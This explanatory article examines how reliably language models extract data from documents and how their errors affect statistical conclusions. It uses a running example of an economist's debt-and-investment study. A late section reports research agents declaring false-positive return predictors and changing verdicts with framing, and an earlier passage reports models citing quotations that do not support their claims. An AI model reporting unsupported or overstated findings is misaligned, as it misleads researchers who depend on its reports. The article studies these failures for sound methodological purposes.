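Real errors are usually not independent. The student records, for example, moved as a unit. The 61% in this calculation matches the 61 perfect documents in *ExtractBench Pro* only by coincidence. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had an average F1 score of 93.1%. If each value had been right with that probability, independently of the others, even a document with only 50 values would have been perfect less than 3% of the time. The errors were instead concentrated in the other 39 documents, where the average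 score was about 82%.

For example, one test document imitates a Form 13F, in which large investment managers list their holdings, followed by several amendments. According to a note on the second page, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. A system that misses the note and copies the original table gets 308 of 3,986 values wrong, even though it has read every number accurately. In another document, which adds up television audience figures, a system that overlooks the limit on a single row gets 21 of 35 values wrong.

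The number of wrong values can therefore be a poor estimate of the number of mistakes behind them. In the economist's table, one misread definition of debt could affect every company that uses the same wording, and those companies may well be in the same industry.

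## Which checks reveal a wrong value?

The economist can't compare 10,000 debt figures with the filings by hand, so the pipeline needs checks that pick out the figures most likely to be wrong. The easiest check is to rerun the extraction and look for changes, since this doesn't require known correct answers. It finds many errors on questions that call for judgment, but it misses every error that recurs. Comparing different models exposes some of those. Errors caused by the pipeline's rules, such as leaving out the relevant pages, are usually found only when someone checks the source.

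### How much repeated extractions differ

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to divide Italian tax-court judgments into the legal questions each court decided, and to list the laws and rulings cited on each question. They ran it twice on 50 judgments, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. The first run found 78 questions and the second found 83, but only 63 appeared in both, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 63 / (78 + 83), or 78.3%. Two tax-law experts working separately on 20 of the judgments agreed more closely, with a score of 88.1%.

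For citations, the two runs scored 73.2% and the experts 97.1%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the experts listed citations for identically worded questions, while the wording of the same question could differ between the two runs, making different citations relevant.

Two runs can produce similar totals yet disagree on individual records. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), GPT-5.4 screened the titles and abstracts of 1,131 studies for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. Of the 316 studies that proved eligible, one run kept 261 and a second kept 262. Yet the runs disagreed on 94 records, and 29 of the eligible studies were kept in only one of the two runs.

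Results were much more stable in a physics project. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, used Claude Fable 5 to extract published limits on dark-matter particles, mostly from curves on graphs, and compared them with a volunteer-maintained repository. They measured differences in dex (1 dex is a factor of ten). Across 92 papers with usable results from two runs, a paper's residual (its typical distance from the repository's curve) usually changed by 0.002 dex, or about 0.5%. The median residual was 0.028 dex (7%) in one run and 0.039 dex (9%) in the other. Most of the distance therefore appeared in both runs, so rerunning the extraction would not have revealed it. Some of it may come from errors in the repository, because people traced many of its curves from the same graphs.

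Extraction seems to be stable when the answer is explicit in the document and unstable when the model has to make a judgment. A graph usually shows where a curve runs, but the model had to decide which issues were "main" in the legal project and what was relevant in the screening project. Even in the physics project, seven papers' residuals changed by at least 0.1 dex (26%), and the two largest changes occurred because the model chose a different physical scenario or rescaling. Temperature doesn't explain the pattern, since the legal project's results varied even at temperature zero, which can happen because of rounding on the server. However, the projects used different models and measures.

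Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they used one model on one set of documents. They extracted details from Slovak verdicts on drunk driving and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and zero means no more than chance would produce.

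| Field | Two runs of GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Terra and the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| License status | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Type of road | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Substance used | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Measuring method | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Reason for the check | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Refused testing | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

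The runs agreed least on the two fields where the human annotators also agreed least, which suggests that the questions were unclear. License status is more worrying because the two runs almost always gave the same answer, but that answer often differed from the answer key. Comparing the model's answers with GPT-5's would have exposed the problem.

In the economist's table, net sales should vary from run to run about as much as vehicle type does. Long-term debt may vary more, because the figure depends on whether the model includes debt due within a year.

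### Why voting leaves shared errors in place

A pipeline can run each filing five times and keep the most common answer. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 filings have a layout that makes the model return last year's debt every time. On each of the other 9,500, every run has an independent 5% chance of error, and the vote goes wrong if at least three of the five runs do. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

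| Filings | Wrong after one run | Wrong after the vote | Filings on which the runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 with independent errors | 475 | 11 | about 2,150 |
| 500 with a shared error | 500 | 500 | 0 |

In this example, voting removes nearly all the independent errors and none of the shared ones. Reviewers who checked only the filings where runs disagreed would read about 2,150 filings to correct 11 errors, and would miss the 500 others because the runs agreed on those wrong answers. Real errors don't divide so neatly into independent and shared, because a hard document makes an error more likely on every run but not certain.

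Using several models doesn't help with an error that all of them share. Gun shows why by writing model A's value as Y + c + a and model B's as Y + c + b, where Y is the correct value, c is the shared error, and a and b are the models' own errors. The difference between the two values is

(Y + c + a) − (Y + c + b) = a − b.

The shared error cancels, so it can be any size without affecting how often the models agree.

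Gun tested this on loan covenants, using four open models that read the same passages from each annual report. Including the debt contracts attached to the reports raised the share of filings in which each model found a numerical covenant limit by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. An analyst who checked only the disagreement rate would not have known that leaving out the contracts had caused the models to miss these limits.

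Gun then had other language models read a sample of filings in full. Where all four models had found a limit, the full reading confirmed it in 138 of 140 filings. Where all four had found none, the full reading found one in 16 of 220. Agreement among the four models was therefore much better evidence that a limit existed than that it didn't. All 16 misses came from rules the models shared, such as which passages the program selected and which quotations it accepted.

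Errors can also be partly shared. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average score of N models, each correct with probability p, when the average correlation between them is ρ:

variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If N models each err with probability p, and their errors are independent, the share that err has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. An average correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the N models are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that judged other models' answers. By this formula, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and even a thousand with the same correlation would be equivalent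 to fewer than five.

### One model five times, or five models once?

In the most direct comparison, from August 2026, combining different models worked better than rerunning one. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven models whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue had followed 23 reporting guidelines. They compared the answers with those of two reviewers, using only the questions on which the reviewers agreed. A majority vote over five runs of the same model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, hardly better than a single run. A vote over one run from each of three models matched them 92.1% of the time, and a vote over one run from each of five models matched them 93.3% of the time.

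The gain of 4.1 points amounts to only seven or eight answers out of about 182, the number of questions (79.1% of 230) on which the reviewers agreed. The 89.2% also appears to be an average over the seven models, because five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro alone matched the reviewers 91.8% of the time. Someone who already uses the best model for a task would gain less by adding others.

Adding weaker models to a majority vote can make the result worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models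 agreed with one another more (kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) than with the human answer (0.52 to 0.60), and their majority vote did no better than the best single model.

Repeated runs still help when a model's errors vary from run to run. In another test by Romanov and colleagues, seven models extracted measurements from 18 papers on heart-muscle proteins, five times each. Kimi K2.6 averaged 82.5% accuracy over its five runs, but the majority answer was right for 89.0% of values. Across all the models, reruns can flag the 19.2% of values that were right in some runs and wrong in others, but not the 4.4% that were wrong in all five.

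Yuan and Ramanathan combined three readings of each of 30 difficult papers, which tripled the cost of extraction but improved the result by only 0.003 dex. For the economist, a second model from another developer is probably a better use of money than four more runs of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. Agreement between two excellent models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

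A model's agreement with itself can be even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 samples per question on graduate-level science problems. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on most questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but only 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. These are older models and unusually hard questions, so the error rates don't apply to filings, but the comparison shows that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more trustworthy.

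### Can a program find the value in the source?

Checking a value against the document can expose errors that all runs and models share. Suppose the tool maker's filing also reports $40.0 million of new borrowing and $65.0 million of repayments during the year. The economist could then apply three checks. The model must supply a quotation containing each figure, the debt figures must add up (175.0 + 40.0 − 65.0 = 150.0), and debt must lie between $1 million and $1 trillion.

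| Wrong value | Quotation | Debt adds up | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented research expense, `18500000` | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Last year's debt, `175000000` | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Debt in the wrong unit, `150000` | Missed | Caught, unless every figure has the same error | Caught |
| Sales recorded as debt, `412600000` | Caught only if the quotation must name the field | Caught | Missed |
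| Missing debt, `null` | Missed | Cannot run | Missed |

A quotation check works best on invented values. Piccioli and colleagues built one for legal citations. Their program looks for the citation's exact text in the judgment, then for the same law or ruling under a standard identifier, and then for its number and year within 100 characters of each other. For general legal principles, such as proportionality, it also requires a match with one of 182 principles that the experts approved. Of 264 citations from the model, 31 were invented. The program removed 29 of them and wrongly removed 7 of the 233 valid ones, so the share of invented citations fell from 11.7% to 0.9%. The two invented citations it missed had a number and year that appeared in the judgment, but they named the wrong court.

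After this check, the experts considered only about 73% of the remaining citations relevant to the legal question. Almost all the others were real citations from the judgment, but the court hadn't relied on them for that question. The program also couldn't restore the 20% to 30% of relevant citations that the model had left out.

A model can quote a source exactly and still fail to support its claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about medical guidelines and required an exact quotation for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In a typical failure, a model advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" but quoted a passage that recommended aspirin without giving a starting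 date.

Most of the support missing from the quotations was in the guidelines. When the researchers had another model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. An incomplete quotation is therefore a poor reason to reject a value outright, although a reviewer can't confirm the value from that quotation alone. Longer claims were harder to support, but Claude Opus 5 still did worse than GPT-5.4 on claims of similar length.

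The tool maker's debt has the same problem. The quotation "Long-term debt at year-end was $150.0" confirms the digits but not the unit or the fiscal year. The unit appears two sentences earlier, in "(Dollars in millions.)", and the year is in the sentence about sales. The economist could require separate quotations for the amount, the unit and the year. Most models supported more of their claims when the researchers told them to quote evidence for every point, though a gap remained.

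Quotation checks need little computing beyond the extra text the model has to write. Their main drawback is that they lose correct values. Only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations in the medical study passed the check, which allowed small formatting differences. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a model proposed 347 positive labels without copying a supporting passage, and the rules changed them all to negative. Nobody knows how many of the 347 were correct. Gun recommends storing unresolved answers as missing, never as zero, so that such cases stay visible.

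Requiring a page number helps when the same words appear in several places, such as a parent company's accounts and a subsidiary's. A page number can't distinguish between two columns on the same page, which is why so many wrong answers passed both checks in Nandula's tests. The greater benefit is that a reviewer can find the passage in seconds. Models are unreliable at counting character positions, so Knap and colleagues ask the model only for the copied text and use a program to locate it.

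### Totals, units and ranges

Arithmetic can catch a figure that appears in the source but belongs to the wrong year, an error that a quotation check misses. If the pipeline returns $175 million as the tool maker's year-end debt, the equation fails, because 175 + 40 − 65 is 150. Accounts contain many such relations, and *FinVerBench* (2026) uses several to verify its test data. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash balance on the cash flow statement must match the cash on the balance sheet.

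These checks miss errors that affect every term equally. If the pipeline reads all four debt figures as thousands instead of millions, the figures still add up. They also add up if the model takes all of them from last year's column. The checks can also miss two mistakes that cancel each other out.

This check requires more extraction and produces more false alarms. To check one debt figure, the pipeline needs three others, and if each of those is right 99% of the time, about 3% of correct debt figures will fail. Some companies will also fail for legitimate reasons, such as debt that came with an acquisition. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that the source may be inconsistent. Records that fail should therefore go to a reviewer instead of a retry loop.

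Unit errors are easier to prevent than to detect. Yuan and Ramanathan originally let the model convert some quantities before passing them to a program that also converted units. Sometimes both converted a value and sometimes neither did, so values the model had read correctly ended up wrong by about 8 dex, a factor of 100 million. They fixed this by having the model copy each number as printed and name its unit, and leaving every conversion to the program. The economist could do the same by extracting `150.0` and "millions" as separate fields.

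A range rule then catches many of the remaining unit errors with almost no extra work. The physicists' rules also rejected any curve taken from a graph that differed from numbers in the text by more than a factor of 100. On 329 papers, this comparison rejected 26 candidate curves, and the unit checks flagged 20 papers for human review. The physicists don't report how many of these rejections and flags were correct. Wide limits miss most errors, since a wrong value such as last year's debt is nearly always a plausible amount, while narrow limits flag unusual companies even when their values are correct.

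For filings, a tighter test is to compare figures across consecutive annual reports. The tool maker's 2025 report gives the previous year's debt as $175.0 million, so the economist can compare this with the figure the pipeline extracted from the 2024 report. If one is a thousand times the other, at least one has the wrong unit. The comparison requires only one extra field, but it misses mistakes that the pipeline makes in both years and flags correct values when a company restates its accounts.

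### Which records should people read?

A person should first check records that fail a source check, especially those with extreme values, and then records on which runs disagree. Romanov and colleagues found that, for questions on reporting guidelines, five unanimous runs matched the reviewers 93.2% of the time, a 4–1 split 65.0% and a 3–2 split 55.2%. A person would therefore find an error in about one in 15 unanimous answers, one in three with a 4–1 split and almost one in two with a 3–2 split.

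Checking only the questions on which the models disagree would still miss many errors. The seven models gave unanimous answers on 81.7% to 92.6% of questions. At 85%, about half of all wrong answers would be unanimous.

The number of disagreements can also overwhelm reviewers. *QuanReview* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's extraction of quantities from 635 documents with existing human annotations. Only 53 documents had no conflicts, and the other 582 produced 3,131 conflicts for people to resolve. A model's stated confidence can help reviewers decide which conflicts to check first. In the dark-matter project, higher confidence generally went with better accuracy, but the relationship varied between models, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

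If most of the conflicts involve one field, rewriting its definition will probably save more work than resolving them one by one. Knap and colleagues revised their instructions after the first round of annotation. Agreement between the two people labeling each verdict's license status then rose from 18% to 74%, and the share of values that the model extracted correctly across all fields rose from 52% to 70%. The annotators had also gained experience by then, which may explain part of the rise in their agreement.

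Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the records that passed every check. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), two automatic graders examined each record. People then read all 51 records on which the graders disagreed, all 12 that both flagged, and 49 chosen at random from those that both accepted. All 49 were valid, but if 6% of the accepted records were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence would require a random sample of about 300 records with no errors.

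The economist should draw part of this sample from filings whose extracted value is `null`, because none of the three source checks can detect an omission. Searching those filings for phrases such as "long-term debt" or "notes payable" would find the most obvious omissions. To find the rest, someone has to read the whole filing, including the pages that the pipeline never sent to the model. The economist should also record each filing's chance of selection, because the statistical corrections for extraction error depend on it.

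Reviewers should record their own answer before they see the pipeline's, so that a plausible wrong figure doesn't influence them. They should also consider that the mistake may be in the reference data. In the study of heart-muscle proteins, almost all the models' answers differed from the published dataset on certain values. When the researchers checked the original papers, they found that the dataset contained a wrong conversion factor, an incorrect temperature and several misassigned magnesium concentrations.

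## Do extraction errors change the conclusions of the analysis?

Some wrong values get past every check, so the economist needs to know if they would change the answer to the original question, which was whether companies with more debt invest less. Several teams have studied this by running the same analysis on human labels and on model labels, or on the output of several models. In the largest test of repeated runs, rerunning a model rarely changed a conclusion. Switching to another model often changed the size of an effect and sometimes its direction. Most of these studies use labels that call for judgment, such as whether a sentence is right-wing, so their error rates are probably higher than the economist should expect when extracting figures printed in filings.

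### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from published social science. In one task, the models decided whether sentences from British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran every regression with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted four kinds of error. Applied to the economist's covenant field, these are:

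| Error | Result with human labels | Result with model labels |
|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | No significant difference between small and large companies | Small companies breach covenants more often |
| Missed effect (Type II) | Small companies breach more often | No significant difference |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | Small companies breach more often | Large companies breach more often |
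| Wrong size (Type M) | Small companies breach more often, by 3 points | Small companies breach more often, by 1 point |

A difference is significant here if its *p-value* is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.

| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Overall risk | Average error in effect size |
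|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% | 77.1% |
| Random guessing | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% | n/a |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect. For GPT-4o, it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3) / 2, or about 31%. The smallest Llama model did barely better than random guessing, which rarely produces a false effect but misses nearly all real ones.

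A false-positive rate of 26% matters most when few of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 hypotheses and 100 are true. With GPT-4o's error rates, the researcher would get about 237 false positives, 64 correct findings and four findings with the wrong sign, so nearly four in five significant results would be wrong.

The estimated sizes were even less reliable than the yes/no conclusions. When GPT-4o's labels led to a correct finding, the estimated effect was within 10% of the human estimate only 2.7% of the time. For an economist who wants to know how much debt reduces investment, and not just whether it does, this is a bigger problem than the 31%.

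The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology. High accuracy didn't guarantee a low risk. On one task with student essays, some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The researchers had dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which should have made the tasks easier.

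The experiment used older models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, which came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025. They also had to answer within 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The current risk could therefore be well below 31%, but no one appears to have repeated the whole experiment with models from 2026.

### Results close to the threshold

When a result is barely significant, a single wrong label can change the conclusion. Suppose people label 500 sentences from Conservative manifestos and 500 from Labour ones, and find 200 right-wing sentences in the Conservative set and 170 in the Labour set. The p-value is 0.049, so the difference is significant. If a model misses one of the 200, the p-value rises to 0.057 and the difference is no longer significant. If the human counts were 250 and 150, the difference would stay significant until the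 model missed about 70 of the Conservative sentences and none of the Labour ones.

Baumann and colleagues found that, among hypotheses that narrowly missed significance with human labels, model labels gave a significant result almost 70% of the time. Some of these apparent false positives may be real effects that the human labels were too few to confirm. The researchers acknowledge that the human results are also estimates, and report that allowing for this changed their overall risk figures very little.

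Extraction errors can make a conclusion wrong even when the p-value is very small. Error rates stayed substantial far from the significance threshold. Differential error can produce such a result, as in the earlier covenant example, where the false difference between small and large companies was about nine times its standard error.

### Choosing a prompt to get a result

Baumann and colleagues report that differences between types of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variance that their statistical model could explain. But they also report that a researcher could produce almost any result by choosing among models and prompts.

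The small percentage measures how much the type of prompt matters on average, after allowing for the accuracy of the labels. The researchers compared prompts with and without worked examples, and detailed prompts with brief ones. Much of the benefit of a good prompt should appear in label accuracy, which accounted for 7.7%. The whole statistical model explained only 15% of the variance in whether a conclusion was wrong.

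Rewording a prompt can change individual results even if it makes no difference on average. Suppose a regression gives a p-value of 0.07. One rewording of the prompt lowers it to 0.04 and another raises it to 0.13. On other hypotheses, the two rewordings have the opposite effects, so neither is better overall. But a researcher who tries both can get a significant result by reporting only the lower p-value.

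The 18 models and five to seven prompts for each task gave at least 90 possible combinations. At least one combination produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without an effect. Among hypotheses with an effect, at least one combination hid the effect for 98.1%, and at least one reversed its sign for 68.3%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered the false-positive figure to 69.7% and the hidden-effect figure to 68.1%.

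These figures are high partly because there were so many attempts. Even if each test had the proper 5% false-positive rate, 90 independent tests would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. The figures also combine the choice of model with the choice of prompt, so they don't support the paper's stronger claim that a handful of rewordings is enough.

Camuffo and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone. They repeatedly asked a language model which of two business descriptions was more likely to succeed. Rearranging the clauses of the question moved the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings that had the same meaning. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder moved them by 85 points, but that arguably changes the question. Among six models given the same wording, the share of answers favoring the first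 description ranged from 15% to 100%. The experiment used only one pair of descriptions and no regression, so it shows that labels can change a great deal, but not how often conclusions would change.

The economist can limit this freedom by fixing the language model, prompt and regression before seeing any estimate of b, and by reporting every combination tried. Rerunning the regression on data extracted by two or three other language models is also worthwhile, as long as the economist reports all the results.

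### Rerunning a model or replacing it

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, reach a much more reassuring conclusion. They ran common finance and accounting tasks 50 times each, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and, for one task, GPT-4o. When the models labeled the sentiment of financial texts, any two runs agreed on 96% to 99% of labels. Agreement was 89% to 93% when the models sorted sentences from US Federal Reserve statements into five grades. GPT-4o mini gave only 56% of those sentences the same grade in all 50 runs.

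Wang and Wang simulated ten million regressions to see how variation between runs affects the results. The conclusion about significance was correct 97.35% of the time, and significant effects almost never had the wrong sign. Wang and Wang infer that researchers have little to gain from "G-hacking", their term for running a language model repeatedly and reporting only the run one likes.

This is compatible with the 31% that Baumann and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different errors. Wang and Wang's simulation measures the effect of differences between runs, so it doesn't measure an error that a model makes in all 50 runs, which a comparison with human labels would count. The simulation also used the length of model-written summaries, not values taken from a document. It is good evidence that modest variation between runs rarely changes a conclusion, but it doesn't show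 that the values are right or that another model would give the same result.

Alex Kim disputes even the narrower conclusion, reporting that measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance in financial research. A rerun may or may not change the result, depending on how much the measure varies and how close the estimate is to the significance threshold. The economist can easily check by extracting the debt figures three times and comparing the estimates of b.

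### Similar accuracy, different errors

Replacing a model can change an estimate even if the new model is just as accurate. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how this happens with a simulation of 10,000 patient records. A researcher uses an AI system to find side effects in doctors' notes, to learn whether a new drug causes more of them than an older one. The drug's true effect, measured as a logistic regression coefficient, is 1.00.

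| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of all labels wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug and 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug and 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate systems score almost the same, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. The least accurate system's errors don't depend on which drug the patient took, so it gives a better estimate than the system with 93.6% accuracy.

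Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models. The first was a trial of a literacy program with 5,494 children in 30 US schools. With human graders, the program improved argumentative essays on social studies by 0.44. The improvement was also significant with every model's labels, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. The choice of model could change a school's decision about whether the program is worth its cost.

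A model's agreement with the human graders did not reliably predict how close its estimate would be to the original effect. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73), but Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, produced an estimate closer to the original effect. A model's scores can correlate highly with human scores even if it marks the essays of children in the program slightly too low, which would shrink the estimated effect.

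In the second study, the direction of the result depended on the model. The study had originally found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad, a difference of about 0.24 in probability. Labels from the two GPT-OSS models reproduced this finding, while labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result. Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on half of the news items. The original labels came from crowdworkers and may also contain errors, but the models contradict one another, so they can't all be right.

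Yang and Wang used greedy decoding and server settings meant to make the output repeatable. Repeatable output therefore doesn't prevent this problem.

Factual data give more reason for optimism. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), open models wrote programs to prepare data from a long-running survey. The data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the same coefficients as the correct data in all six regressions. The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, made a recoding mistake that changed one coefficient from −£38.64 to £10.60. Its programs ran without warnings and its tables looked normal, so finding the mistake required a careful comparison with the correct data. If the economist's debt figures behave like these survey variables, a good enough model could leave b almost unchanged.

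### Stock returns and trading

In the most relevant finance study, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models from different developers scored 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions, on 13 measures such as sentiment and climate risk. The researchers then regressed each company's abnormal stock return around the call on each model's score, keeping everything else the same.

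| Measure | Relationship with returns across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive and significant for all |
| Uncertainty | Negative and significant for all |
| Climate risk | Coefficients from −0.4 to +0.2, significant only for Qwen |
| Management clarity | Significant for only one model |
| Specificity ratio | Significant only for the Mistral and OpenAI models |

For sentiment and uncertainty, all the models led to the same qualitative conclusion, although the size of the coefficient varied by up to 60%. For the other three measures, whether the result was significant depended on the model. A single significant result out of seven is weak evidence, because if a measure had no relationship with returns and the seven tests were independent, at least one would be significant about 30% of the time.

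Sometimes the models interpreted a measure differently. During one call, Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs at length. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 on a scale that starts at zero, while Qwen mentioned the same discussion and gave zero. Qwen and the Anthropic model each gave zero to more than 99% of calls, so a researcher using either would have had almost no variation in political risk to study.

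A precise definition isn't enough when the model also has to do the arithmetic. The specificity ratio is the number of names, dates, amounts and similar details divided by the total number of words, and the models had to calculate it themselves. Their word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri used the correct word count instead, the average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The economist should likewise ask the model only for debt and assets, and use a program to calculate their ratio.

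Averaging the seven models' scores gave dependable rankings of the calls for ten of the 13 measures, but dependable score levels for only five. The seven were inexpensive models chosen in November 2025. Newer, more capable models disagreed less, but still substantially. The study has no correct answers to compare the scores with, so it can show how much the choice of model matters but not which model is right.

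The size of a trading signal also depends on the model. In *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026), the coefficient linking news sentiment to the next day's return was 0.312 with Llama 3 and 0.158 with FinBERT, an older model for financial text. A simple word count gave 0.049, which was not significant. Some of the gap may come from differences in how spread out each model's scores are, but Llama 3's scores also explained more of the variation in returns.

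A backtest can be profitable even when the signal behind it is weak. In *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, Yerra and Allam (2026) had GPT-4o score about 40,000 news articles on 30 technology-heavy NASDAQ stocks for sentiment, risk, confidence and expected volatility. They used the scores to pick ten stocks a day from 2019 to 2023.

| Strategy | Total return |
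|---|---|
| Hold all 30 stocks equally | 244% |
| GPT-4o's four scores | 307% |
| FinBERT's scores, same trading rule | 386% |
| GPT-4o's four scores combined differently, same trading rule | 434% |

Yerra and Allam conclude that most of the GPT-4o strategy's apparent 63-point gain over the market came from the mix of companies it happened to favor. When they split the stocks into three groups by amount of news coverage, the strategy did worse in every group than holding the same stocks throughout. Raising trading costs from 0.1% to 0.2% per trade also eliminated the advantage. They scored the articles only once, so the experiment can't show how much the return would change on a rerun. GPT-4o's training data also reach into 2023, so they may have included how some of the stories turned out.

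### When the model also judges the result

Some researchers also let an AI agent run the analysis, which can produce a false finding from accurate data. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave three commercial agents simulated monthly returns and eight possible predictors. None of the predictors was related to returns in 110 of the datasets, and one was weakly related in another 80. Liu ran the agents with and without an instruction to report success only if the result was significant at the 5% level after allowing for everything they had tried.

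| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Real predictors found, no rule | Real predictors found, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

A conventional statistical test had 8% false positives and found 56% of the real predictors. Without the rule, all three agents found more real predictors but also reported more false positives. When Liu adjusted the test to give as many false positives as each agent, none of the agents was clearly better than the test at finding real predictors.

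The verdicts also depended on what the agents were told beforehand. In a related experiment, GPT-6.1 Terra reported success in 34% of datasets after reading that market timing was very unlikely to work, and in 87% after reading that earlier research supported it. An economist who uses an agent for extraction should therefore run the regression in ordinary code, with a test chosen in advance.

### Human labels or a statistical correction?

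Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels, and their results look discouraging for statistical correction. Replacing some of a model's labels with human ones, without any correction, left a false-positive rate of 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels alone gave about 10%. The corrections also controlled false positives, and one reached the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But they missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected mixes of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

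Most of that increase probably occurs because 100 human labels are too few to detect any but large differences. If they are split evenly between two groups, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points. That difference falls to about 9 points with 1,000 labels and about 3 with 10,000. An uncorrected regression treats thousands of model labels as correct, so it can detect small differences, including ones created by the model's errors. A correction gives a wider confidence interval because it accounts for those errors.

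Using 1,000 human labels alone gave an overall risk of about 20%, lower than any method that used a model. It also gave the best trade-off when the researchers varied the significance threshold. This result is harder to explain because, in theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well in large samples, since it can give the model's labels little weight.

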